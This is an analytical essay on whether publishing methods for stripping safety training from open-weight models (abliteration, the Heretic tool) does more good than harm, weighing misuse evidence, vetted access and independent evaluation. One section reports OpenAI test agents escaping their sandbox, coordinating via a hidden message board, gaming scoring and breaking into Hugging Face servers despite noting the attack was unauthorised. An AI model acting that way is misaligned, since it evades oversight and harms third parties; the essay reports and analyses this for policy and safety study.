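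Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, gave CBS News an example to argue that "abliterated" shouldn't be taken to mean "harmful". After OpenAI agents hacked its servers, Hugging Face asked advanced hosted models to help investigate. The models refused because they misidentified the investigation as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. The example shows that refusals can obstruct defenders, but Jernite didn't say that the Chinese models were altered. An ordinary model that refuses less often may have been enough.

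Officials have also used models without safeguards to explain the danger to politicians. In April 2026, NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee let members of the US Congress question such models at a private demonstration. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models had answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. Such answers are alarming to see, but a politician isn't well placed to judge whether they would work, and the hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is obtaining the fissile material.

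Few of these uses require thousands of public models. A police force that wants to simulate an attack needs one good altered model, and a security firm may need several. Public copies matter more to people who can't make an altered model or get approved access to one, including hobbyists who object to large AI companies deciding what they may ask.

### Known misuse

There is little public evidence of harm from altered models specifically. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, somebody in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The cybercrime forum user who wanted to make scam calls was advised to try Heretic. The Trump Tower claim may have been a boast, and neither post shows that anyone carried out the plan.

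The extremist chatbot is the clearest case, because Tech Against Terrorism could examine the product. It answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and paid tribute to a named terrorist. Public evidence shows only that it was for sale, not how many people bought access or what they did with it. Apart from this chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence in its autumn report that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it had tested. That finding deserves some weight because the organisation has no reason to play down the danger. It wants platforms to restrict altered models and asks governments and developers to fund independent tests.

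Terrorists' use of AI in general is much better documented. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorism or mass violence in which AI provided operational assistance. The cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that terrorists have used AI for recruitment and attack planning since at least 2023, and have repeatedly exploited frontier models. In one case, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The plotters' engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build the device, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

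These deaths should not count as harm from safety removal. ChatGPT is a hosted model with safeguards, and the public accounts don't show whether the attack would have failed without it. If anything, the case suggests that some attackers don't need an altered model, which reduces the extra harm attributable to publishing removal methods. That could change if hosted models became much harder to trick, because people they refused would have more reason to look for an altered one.

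### Why missing evidence proves little

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they ask. People can download some reposted copies without logging in. The company behind a hosted chatbot, however, may have records of a conversation that investigators can request after an attack. A list of known cases will therefore tend to underrepresent altered models compared with hosted ones.

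This could make the known cases badly misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 plotters use AI, 80 with a hosted chatbot and 20 with an altered model at home. Investigators discover the AI's role in half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second. The public would hear of 40 cases with hosted chatbots and one with an altered model, so altered models would appear to account for about 2% of cases when they accounted for 20%. But the public would hear of the same cases if only one plotter had used an altered model and investigators had discovered it. We can't tell from the known cases which situation is real, so they support neither the claim that misuse is widespread nor the claim that it hardly exists.

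The lack of evidence is more informative about some harms than others. Mass-casualty attacks are rare, and afterwards police search the attackers' homes and devices thoroughly. If altered models had contributed to many successful attacks, somebody would probably have found out. But investigations and trials can take years, and by the end of November 2026 Heretic had been available for only a year.

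Fraud is much harder to assess. A scam message doesn't show which model wrote it, the victim may never report it, and police seldom recover the computer it came from. Altered models could therefore have written very large numbers of scam messages without a single confirmed case. Researchers can watch the forums where criminals exchange advice, and Alice found the recommendation of Heretic this way. But people who already have a working model have little reason to post about it.

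## Would the work continue in private if nobody published it?

The displacement claim combines three predictions about what would happen if publishing stopped: other people would find the methods independently, they would keep using them, and the public would know less. One can be true without the others. For example, even if criminals never worked out abliteration without help, the public would still lose an independent check on what developers say.

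### Would other people find the methods?

The clearest case of independent discovery involves Palisade Research, which studies what attackers could do with current AI systems. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, described the work to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. In the summer of 2023, Ladish's team set out to reverse the safety training of a chat model based on Meta's first Llama. A few weeks later, Meta released Llama 2, whose safeguards had taken a great deal of work, and the team switched to it. The team removed the safeguards, even from the 70-billion-parameter version, with further training that cost no more than a couple of hundred dollars. It wrote two papers but limited the detail in them because it didn't want to make removal easy for other people.

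Filan recalled at least three papers from around October 2023 that did basically the same thing, though he may have been counting Palisade's own. By the time of the interview, Ladish saw much less reason for caution because many people had shown other methods.

This is good evidence that researchers would have found the weakness without Palisade. Ladish thought that most people already expected safety training to be cheap to reverse but that nobody had tested it. The release of Llama 2 then gave everyone the same obvious model to test in the same month. If Palisade had published nothing, other researchers would probably have found the basic result a few weeks later.

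The discovery is much weaker evidence about criminals. The people who made it together had similar training, read the same papers and stood to gain from being first. A fraudster wants a model that writes scam messages and has no reason to care how it came to do so. In two cases, criminals were borrowing or repackaging other people's work. The would-be scam caller on the cybercrime forum had to ask other users for a tool. A subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was resold, jailbroken access to Grok, a commercial hosted model, according to research described by Todd in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.

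Criminals who discover methods themselves are unlikely to announce them, so the known cases probably make criminals look more reliant on other people's work than they are. Some are also very skilled. Ladish cites Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into Nvidia and Microsoft, and says most government hackers are far more capable. A spy agency is unlikely to need a published paper to retrain a model. It is therefore plausible that governments and the best criminal groups would find these methods on their own, but there is little reason to expect the same of ordinary fraudsters or isolated extremists.

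Ladish's change of mind also shows how the argument can reinforce itself, since each new paper makes the next one look harmless. Palisade's caution lost its point because other people had published, which is different from attackers working out the methods privately. If every group had withheld the details, Ladish would have had less reason to relax.

Several groups found at the same time that safety training can be removed cheaply, but abliteration followed in 2024 and Heretic only in November 2025. Within a year Heretic became the most widely used tool of its kind, according to Head Topics. This is weak evidence that no such tool would have appeared for some time without Weidmann, because few people will bother to write another once a good free one exists.

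### Would people keep using them?

Plenty of private use already exists alongside the open work, and it isn't limited to developers who test their own models without refusals. Abliteration.ai, a startup founded in 2025 in Palo Alto, California, has security firms among its customers. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. In September 2026 SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, described a service that lets customers query altered versions of open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a web browser or their own software.

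Devon, a co-founder of the company, said its aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating bad actors. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to do harm.

Both may be right, since the company does little to find out who its customers are. According to Fame Systems, it doesn't require standard identity checks, on the grounds that they are bad at separating legitimate use from abuse and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. It also doesn't store customers' questions or the answers they get. This protects security firms testing clients' confidential systems, but it could leave investigators with nothing to examine after a crime.

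The company has a point that an identity check doesn't show what a customer intends. But a check can still deter people who would rather not leave their names, and it gives the police somewhere to start. A service that keeps neither names nor conversations offers much of the privacy of a model on a home computer, without the trouble of running one. The company does offer customers a tool for setting their own limits, and SC Media reports that the company was working on ways to prevent violence.

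Other sellers don't claim to help defenders. Markovic reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) that researchers at the security company Sophos found an uncensored AI service for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. It could write malware and was sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. People who pay a monthly fee for this are unlikely to lose interest if academics stop publishing.

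The supply is less certain to continue. Abliteration.ai relies on models that other companies release openly and on a method of altering them that academics and hobbyists developed in public. If people stopped publishing new removal methods, sellers could keep using the old ones until a developer built safeguards that resisted them. Sellers would then have to do their own research. A company with paying customers might well do so, but a forum seller who only repackages other people's models might not.

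Some hobbyist work also depends on being seen. Eric Hartford, who makes unrestricted models, told 404 Media that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for the computing behind one of them, Dolphin (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*). The firm had no control over the project and asked only to decide whether Hartford should thank it at the release. It also planned a dinner where grant recipients could meet and perhaps come up with startup ideas. Much of this would make no sense for a model Hartford kept to himself. Hobbyists who work for recognition, grants or contacts would have less reason to continue in private, although those who only want a model for themselves would carry on.

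If publishing stopped, use would probably shrink and shift towards paid services. That might make it easier to control, because a government can impose duties on a company with an office, a website and a way of taking payments, but can't supervise thousands of people running models at home. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends obligations that cover inference providers, the companies that run models for other people. These obligations could apply to a service such as Abliteration.ai even if the removal methods stay public, but would do little about anonymous sellers abroad.

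### What would the public stop knowing?

The prediction that the public would know less without publication has the best support. In 2023 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would prioritise safety in Llama 2, and Ladish thought the company had done a decent job. Anyone who relied on Meta's account of its safety training could have concluded that the model was safe to release. Ladish wanted everybody to know how easily such safeguards can be removed, and says this was a large part of the reason for the research.

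If AI companies are to police themselves, the public needs outsiders who can tell when they have failed. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that American technology leaders signed a document at the White House at the end of September 2026 agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". On the same day, Anthropic published its warning about GLM-5.3, and that warning relied partly on abliteration. Wright also recounts a BBC report that the Chinese company Moonshot had begun an internal investigation after outside security researchers got two of its Kimi models to give instructions for biological weapons and assassinations.

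Anthropic has the staff to develop its own removal methods, so it could have tested GLM-5.3 even if nobody had published abliteration. But because the technique is public, other people can repeat the test instead of relying on a competitor's results. Smaller groups gain more from publication, since a counterterrorism charity or a university department may not be able to develop a removal method for its own tests.

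Palisade nevertheless informed the public while withholding some of what it knew. Its papers reported that the safeguards could be removed, roughly what this cost, and what the altered models would then do. The risk of public ignorance is a strong reason to publish something, but a much weaker reason to publish every detail.

### Unrestricted models for the powerful alone

Weidmann, who has since died, opposed private work for a different reason. He feared that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, their power would become permanent. "There's too much power in AI," he said in the NPR report carried by WXXI News, and he complained that the big companies' rules created a "stifling intellectual climate".

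On this view, the claim that the work would continue in private is a warning about inequality. If publishing stopped, governments and AI companies would keep using models without refusals, and only the public would lose access to them. That much is correct, because a company that trains a model can always run it without safeguards, while an ordinary user depends on others to release the weights and alter them.

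Public tools for removing safeguards do little to close the gap between individuals and the leading AI companies. The most common altered models are small enough to run on a home computer, while the leading companies have far more capable models and enough computing power to run thousands of copies. Someone who removes a small model's refusals is free of its developer's rules but still has far less power than the developer. Releasing capable models does more to spread power than publishing ways to alter them.

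Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made that case in an open letter in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering banning the use of Chinese open models in the United States. Huang wrote that startups, universities and public institutions could build on open models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. All of these companies have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. The benefits Huang described don't require anyone to remove a model's safeguards, because a startup can build a useful product on a model that still refuses to help make nerve gas.

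Weidmann's later argument is harder to answer. DonanımHaber reports that in his last public message about Heretic, on 28 November 2026, he predicted that people would come to see the world through AI, and that being able to control one's own model would become a matter of freedom of thought. People can see the world through a small model as well as a large one. The concern is real, because the people who decide what a model won't discuss may be censors. Nous Research, for example, retrained an Alibaba model to stop it repeating the Chinese government's line.

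A critic can accept this and still object to removing every refusal. Nous Research changed how a model talks about politics, and that doesn't require making the model provide recipes for explosives. But somebody then has to decide which refusals count as censorship and which as safety, and Weidmann didn't trust anyone to make that decision for other people. Those who share that distrust will want fully unrestricted models to be public even if some crime results. Others will think that protecting everyone else from a company's bad judgement doesn't justify giving a harmful minority access to weapons advice. Better measurements of misuse would help to establish how much harm results, but people would still have to judge whether it was acceptable.

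### Why "it will happen anyway" is not enough

Even if private work would certainly continue, the number of people who could use it matters. Kawin Ethayarajh told the Financial Times, in the article reprinted by The Irish Times, that removing safety features might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" but had become much easier for the average person. Alan Woodward grants that it may be inevitable that determined criminals will remove safeguards on their own. But mass distribution happens because people choose to publish tools and finished models and platforms choose to host them.

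AI could increase different crimes in different ways. Ladish, who has also worked on biosecurity policy, points out that there are very few bioterrorists, mainly because few people have both the ability and the desire to kill on that scale. If AI made ten times as many people capable, it might turn a remote danger into a serious one, even though a few experts already had the ability. Many people are already motivated to commit online fraud and extortion, so the main effect there may be to let each of them do more. Ladish's team was building tools that gather facts about a person and use them to write a deceptive email, which he noted people could already do by hand. Automating this saves time, so the same criminal can approach many more victims.

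The date matters as well. Suppose that 500 people would have a removal method today even if nobody published it, and that another 20,000 would get it when it leaked three years later. If someone publishes it now, all 20,500 have it at once. Both courses end with the same number of people, so it is true that everyone would have got the method anyway. But publication gives 20,000 people an extra three years with it. If one in a thousand of them means harm, that is 20 more dangerous people for three years. (All these figures are invented.)

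Much shorter delays can be valuable too. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Businesses and governments took sites offline while they installed the fix. Abliteration.ai launched a cheaper version of its service during this period, as Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. An attacker has many more targets if they get a model that will exploit such flaws while sites are still unprotected, rather than a month later.

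Delay can also hurt defenders. Ladish said in the interview that an altered Llama 2 would answer anything but wasn't clever enough to help much with most of it. Revealing the weakness in 2023 therefore did little harm, and it warned governments and developers before open-weight models could do serious damage. If the discovery had stayed private until 2026, officials might have learned how weak the safeguards were from a model that could already write working attacks on a browser.

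If others would probably discover a basic weakness later, that is a good reason to reveal it early, while models are less capable. But it is a poor reason to release a more convenient tool for removing safeguards from today's models, because people already know about the weakness and the models can do much more harm.

Secrets don't always last as long as people hope. Meta originally gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who asked for them, but someone leaked them publicly within a couple of weeks. Ladish thought this was predictable once thousands of people had access. A removal method shared with thousands of approved researchers probably won't stay private for years, though one known to only five people at one laboratory may.

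### What would count as evidence?

The most direct evidence for displacement would be a fall in publication without a matching fall in use. If researchers and hobbyists released half as many methods and altered models, but just as many people kept using models without safeguards, the supporters' prediction would look sound. If use fell too, publication would evidently have been supplying many of the users. Nobody has been able to make this comparison yet, because publication has grown quickly since 2024.

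Private use would be hard to measure. Downloads from Hugging Face would fall if people posted fewer models there, whether or not private use replaced them. Investigators could instead record how often they find altered models on seized devices, or how many customers the paid services have. They would need to focus on models released after publication fell, because copies downloaded earlier would keep working for years.

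Private activity is easy to undercount, even when a lot is at stake. Ladish compares leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's targets with what was known about those break-ins at the time, and says that many victims had no idea they had been hacked. Similarly, if the use of altered models appeared to fall, people might just have become better at hiding it.

Small changes in what is available have already happened, but they are poor tests of whether the work would continue in private. After a legal notice on behalf of Meta, the Heretic project removed all its altered versions of Llama, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a repost of the project's announcement. Someone who wanted one could still keep an old copy, run Heretic on the original, or switch to an altered model from another company. Weidmann had also been working to keep Heretic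 available in case Hugging Face and similar platforms took down abliterated models. If altered models move from one website to another, they are still public and people can still examine them.

A test began on 28 November 2026, when Weidmann archived Heretic and ended its development. DonanımHaber reports that he named no successor and left users to decide how to continue. If abliterated versions of models released in 2027 still appear within about three days, the work doesn't depend on any one person. If they take weeks, one volunteer's decision to publish and maintain a tool mattered a great deal. Either result will be better evidence about hobbyists than about criminals. Because the existing code remains public, the test will show the effect of ending a tool's development, not the effect of never releasing it.

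## Can vetted access and closed testing serve defenders as well?

When an American advisory board wanted to withhold details of the bird flu experiments, nobody had a working system for passing those details to the scientists who needed them. AI companies now have something similar for hacking. They let approved organisations use models with fewer safeguards, and let chosen outsiders test such models and publish the results. If this works, defenders get help from the models and the public learns about the risks without anyone publishing a method for removing safeguards.

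### Who gets a less restricted model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, routes questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Mythos 5 is the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, which had already given about 200 organisations, including the US government, access to an earlier Mythos model.

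OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. It is meant for security work that general models often refuse, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has two levels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Blue members use general models, with some safeguards, for defensive tasks such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red also covers offensive work, and only its vetted members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

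Each company chooses whom to admit. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Individuals can apply, but the last criterion presumably favours a large security firm over a volunteer who maintains one piece of software. Under the programme's earlier terms, approved users could do only their own internal security work, which excluded anyone who wanted to build a service for clients.

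The US government can overrule the companies. In mid-June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026). Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions were to get it, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

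Defenders who relied on either model lost access overnight, through no fault of their own. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a defender who has downloaded it. Criminals can keep their copies too, but this permanence makes the model dependable for everyone else.

Anthropic still restricts the current version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations. Security teams apply through its Cyber Verification Program, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also wants to reach hospitals and utilities by building its models into security products they already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A hospital could then benefit without applying, but it would depend on what the product's maker chose to include.

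Vetted access is much less useful to people who study safeguards. Approved users can query a less restricted model but don't receive its weights, so a university group can't use it to work out why refusals are fragile or to test new ways to make them harder to remove.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best test so far of whether defenders can manage with hosted models is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which Yacine Jernite described to CBS News. The intruder spent a weekend inside part of the company's systems, and staff wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Leading hosted models blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of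 the usual days, and it didn't require sending the attack data or the stolen passwords and keys outside the company.

Hugging Face could see that the intruder was a system of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. It didn't know whose they were. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test.

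In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to build working attacks on flawed software. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) described both as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", but it has not said that it removed the refusals entirely. It had also turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests on its public service, to measure the most the models could do.

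The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, with access only to an internal service for installing software. Many were stuck, and some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the software service and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face passwords that other people had carelessly exposed.

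OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had at first said the agents were looking for answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, and none of this would have raised their marks.

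By 13 July the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July, the agents overloaded the software service until it crashed. After discovering that agents had taken control of the service, staff repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the managers who handled the July crash didn't know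 about the message board.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intrusion had affected its data. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert.

### What defenders needed

The intrusion is a strong argument for defenders having a model that will answer them, but a much weaker one for publishing removal methods. Hugging Face doesn't describe altering GLM-5.2, and the ordinary version was apparently enough. If GLM-5.2 had refused too, an altered copy might have been the only capable model available that week, and a published removal method would then have helped a defender directly.

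Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

Vetted access would probably have got round the refusals if Hugging Face had been approved beforehand, but OpenAI added it to its trusted access programme after the intrusion. A company under attack can't wait for somebody to review its application. Hugging Face would also have had to send the evidence, including working passwords, to an outside company. If that company had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would have given the evidence to the intruder's owner without either company knowing. Anthropic keeps data from its newest models for 30 days to help it detect attacks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, whereas paying users of its earlier models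 could opt out. That's a sensible precaution against misuse, but some investigators could not accept it.

Smaller organisations may also struggle to run a local model. GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware, and most companies have nobody who can set it up. A security firm with vetted access may be the more realistic source of help for them.

### What private testing hid

In July OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers, failed to contain agents with weakened refusals, although the usual argument for keeping models with their safeguards removed private is that a large developer can contain them better than the public can. Nobody at Hugging Face could have known that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of these agents, or that agents had already escaped the same controls in May. A hobbyist running an altered model on a home computer does not have nearly the resources to cause an accident of this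 kind.

The weakened refusals weren't the only cause. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing the systems around it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on. A model taught to refuse hackers' requests might still have misbehaved while pursuing a task it had accepted.

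Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the intrusion. In preliminary experiments, its models were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the public product's instructions and software. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran those experiments after the intrusion, and the METR and Redwood investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

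Publishing removal methods wouldn't have exposed this risk. Outsiders had no copy of the research model to alter, and they couldn't have learned about OpenAI's network by studying abliteration. To see the risk, they would have needed to know about the earlier escapes. METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges 80 incidents of lost control at that company alone, though the two counts probably use different definitions.

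### A closed test with public results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test more carefully in November. It had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network with no internet access, and monitored the models separately to keep them within bounds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI published the results on 1 December.

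AISI had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's credential for the part of the network that held the imaginary company's research, and gave them no hints. It had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

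| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models treated the task as research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, an approach AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

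Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. The models' hacking safeguards were off. A setup error let them reach internal systems immediately, though without any login, so they didn't have to break in from outside. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, one important Windows protection was switched off, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The result therefore doesn't show that a criminal with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-run company.

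In other respects AISI may have underestimated the models, since a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But $168 is surely less than an expert would charge for 15 hours of this work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, couldn't do it for any amount AISI spent.

Defenders could act on these results without access to the models. Peter Haigh of the NCSC told British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days. Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach this level of ability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. His warning gave attackers neither a method for removing safeguards nor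 an unrestricted model.

### Why outsiders can't run this test themselves

OpenAI keeps the weights of the Astra models private, so testers need the company to turn off the safeguards. Jailbreaks are a poor substitute, because a failed one would show only that the safeguards worked that time. Only closed testing can show defenders what Astra can do before criminals can download the same ability. Defenders who relied on published removal methods alone would have found out only when open-weight models caught up, which is about when criminals could download them.

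OpenAI has given other testers similar help. It gave an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. It also worked with the security firm Irregular to test GPT-6 Astra on a set of 226 hacking problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. AISI and Irregular both found a large improvement using different tests, so AISI's setup error is less likely to explain its result.

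But every one of these tests depended on the developer's consent. In June METR (2026) tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its guardrails off. Its report opens by warning that METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A reader of such a report can't tell whether it would have appeared if the findings had been worse.

### How free are the testers to report?

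AI companies have started to give some testers more independence. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

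That right to object matters a great deal because it lets readers, who can't judge the redacted material themselves, learn that a tester thought a redaction unjustified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason protects the public and the second protects Anthropic, but the same fact can fall under both. For example, the details of how a company trains a model may be a trade secret and also explain why the model is dangerous.

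OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four "embedded assessors", all research organisations that study AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which employees it may speak to |
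| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience |

The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers think the arrangements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be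 enough*, 2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, which could well discourage someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to embed them voluntarily, but insists that this doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems fair. The terms are better than those METR had in June, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo publicly explain the limits it worked under. Apollo's six staff will be at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment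 Pilot with OpenAI*.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a narrow scope can leave out. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they pointed out. But their remit excluded the earlier escapes during training and OpenAI's handling of the incident. An outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI with another such test would most want to know why staff had missed the warnings, and the only account of that is OpenAI's.

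The investigators also had far more material than they could read, which made their broad access less useful. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

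OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying whether models misbehave on their own. That is an obvious priority after July, but defenders won't learn from it what a criminal could do with a model whose safeguards were off. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, the field in which refusals hide the most about what models can do. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom once the review is done.

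## How much can be published without handing over the method?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, which left time between releases to study the risks.

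In August, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full model. They had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many other people could do the same, so OpenAI's delay offered little protection.

Two graduates released their own version of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model, working from OpenAI's published description. Their success suggests that OpenAI couldn't have kept GPT-2 to itself for long, but delaying the full release may still have been useful. During the nine-month staged release, OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, though it didn't consider this accurate enough to rely on alone. Other people's restraint also mattered. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced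 GPT-2 and would release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others.

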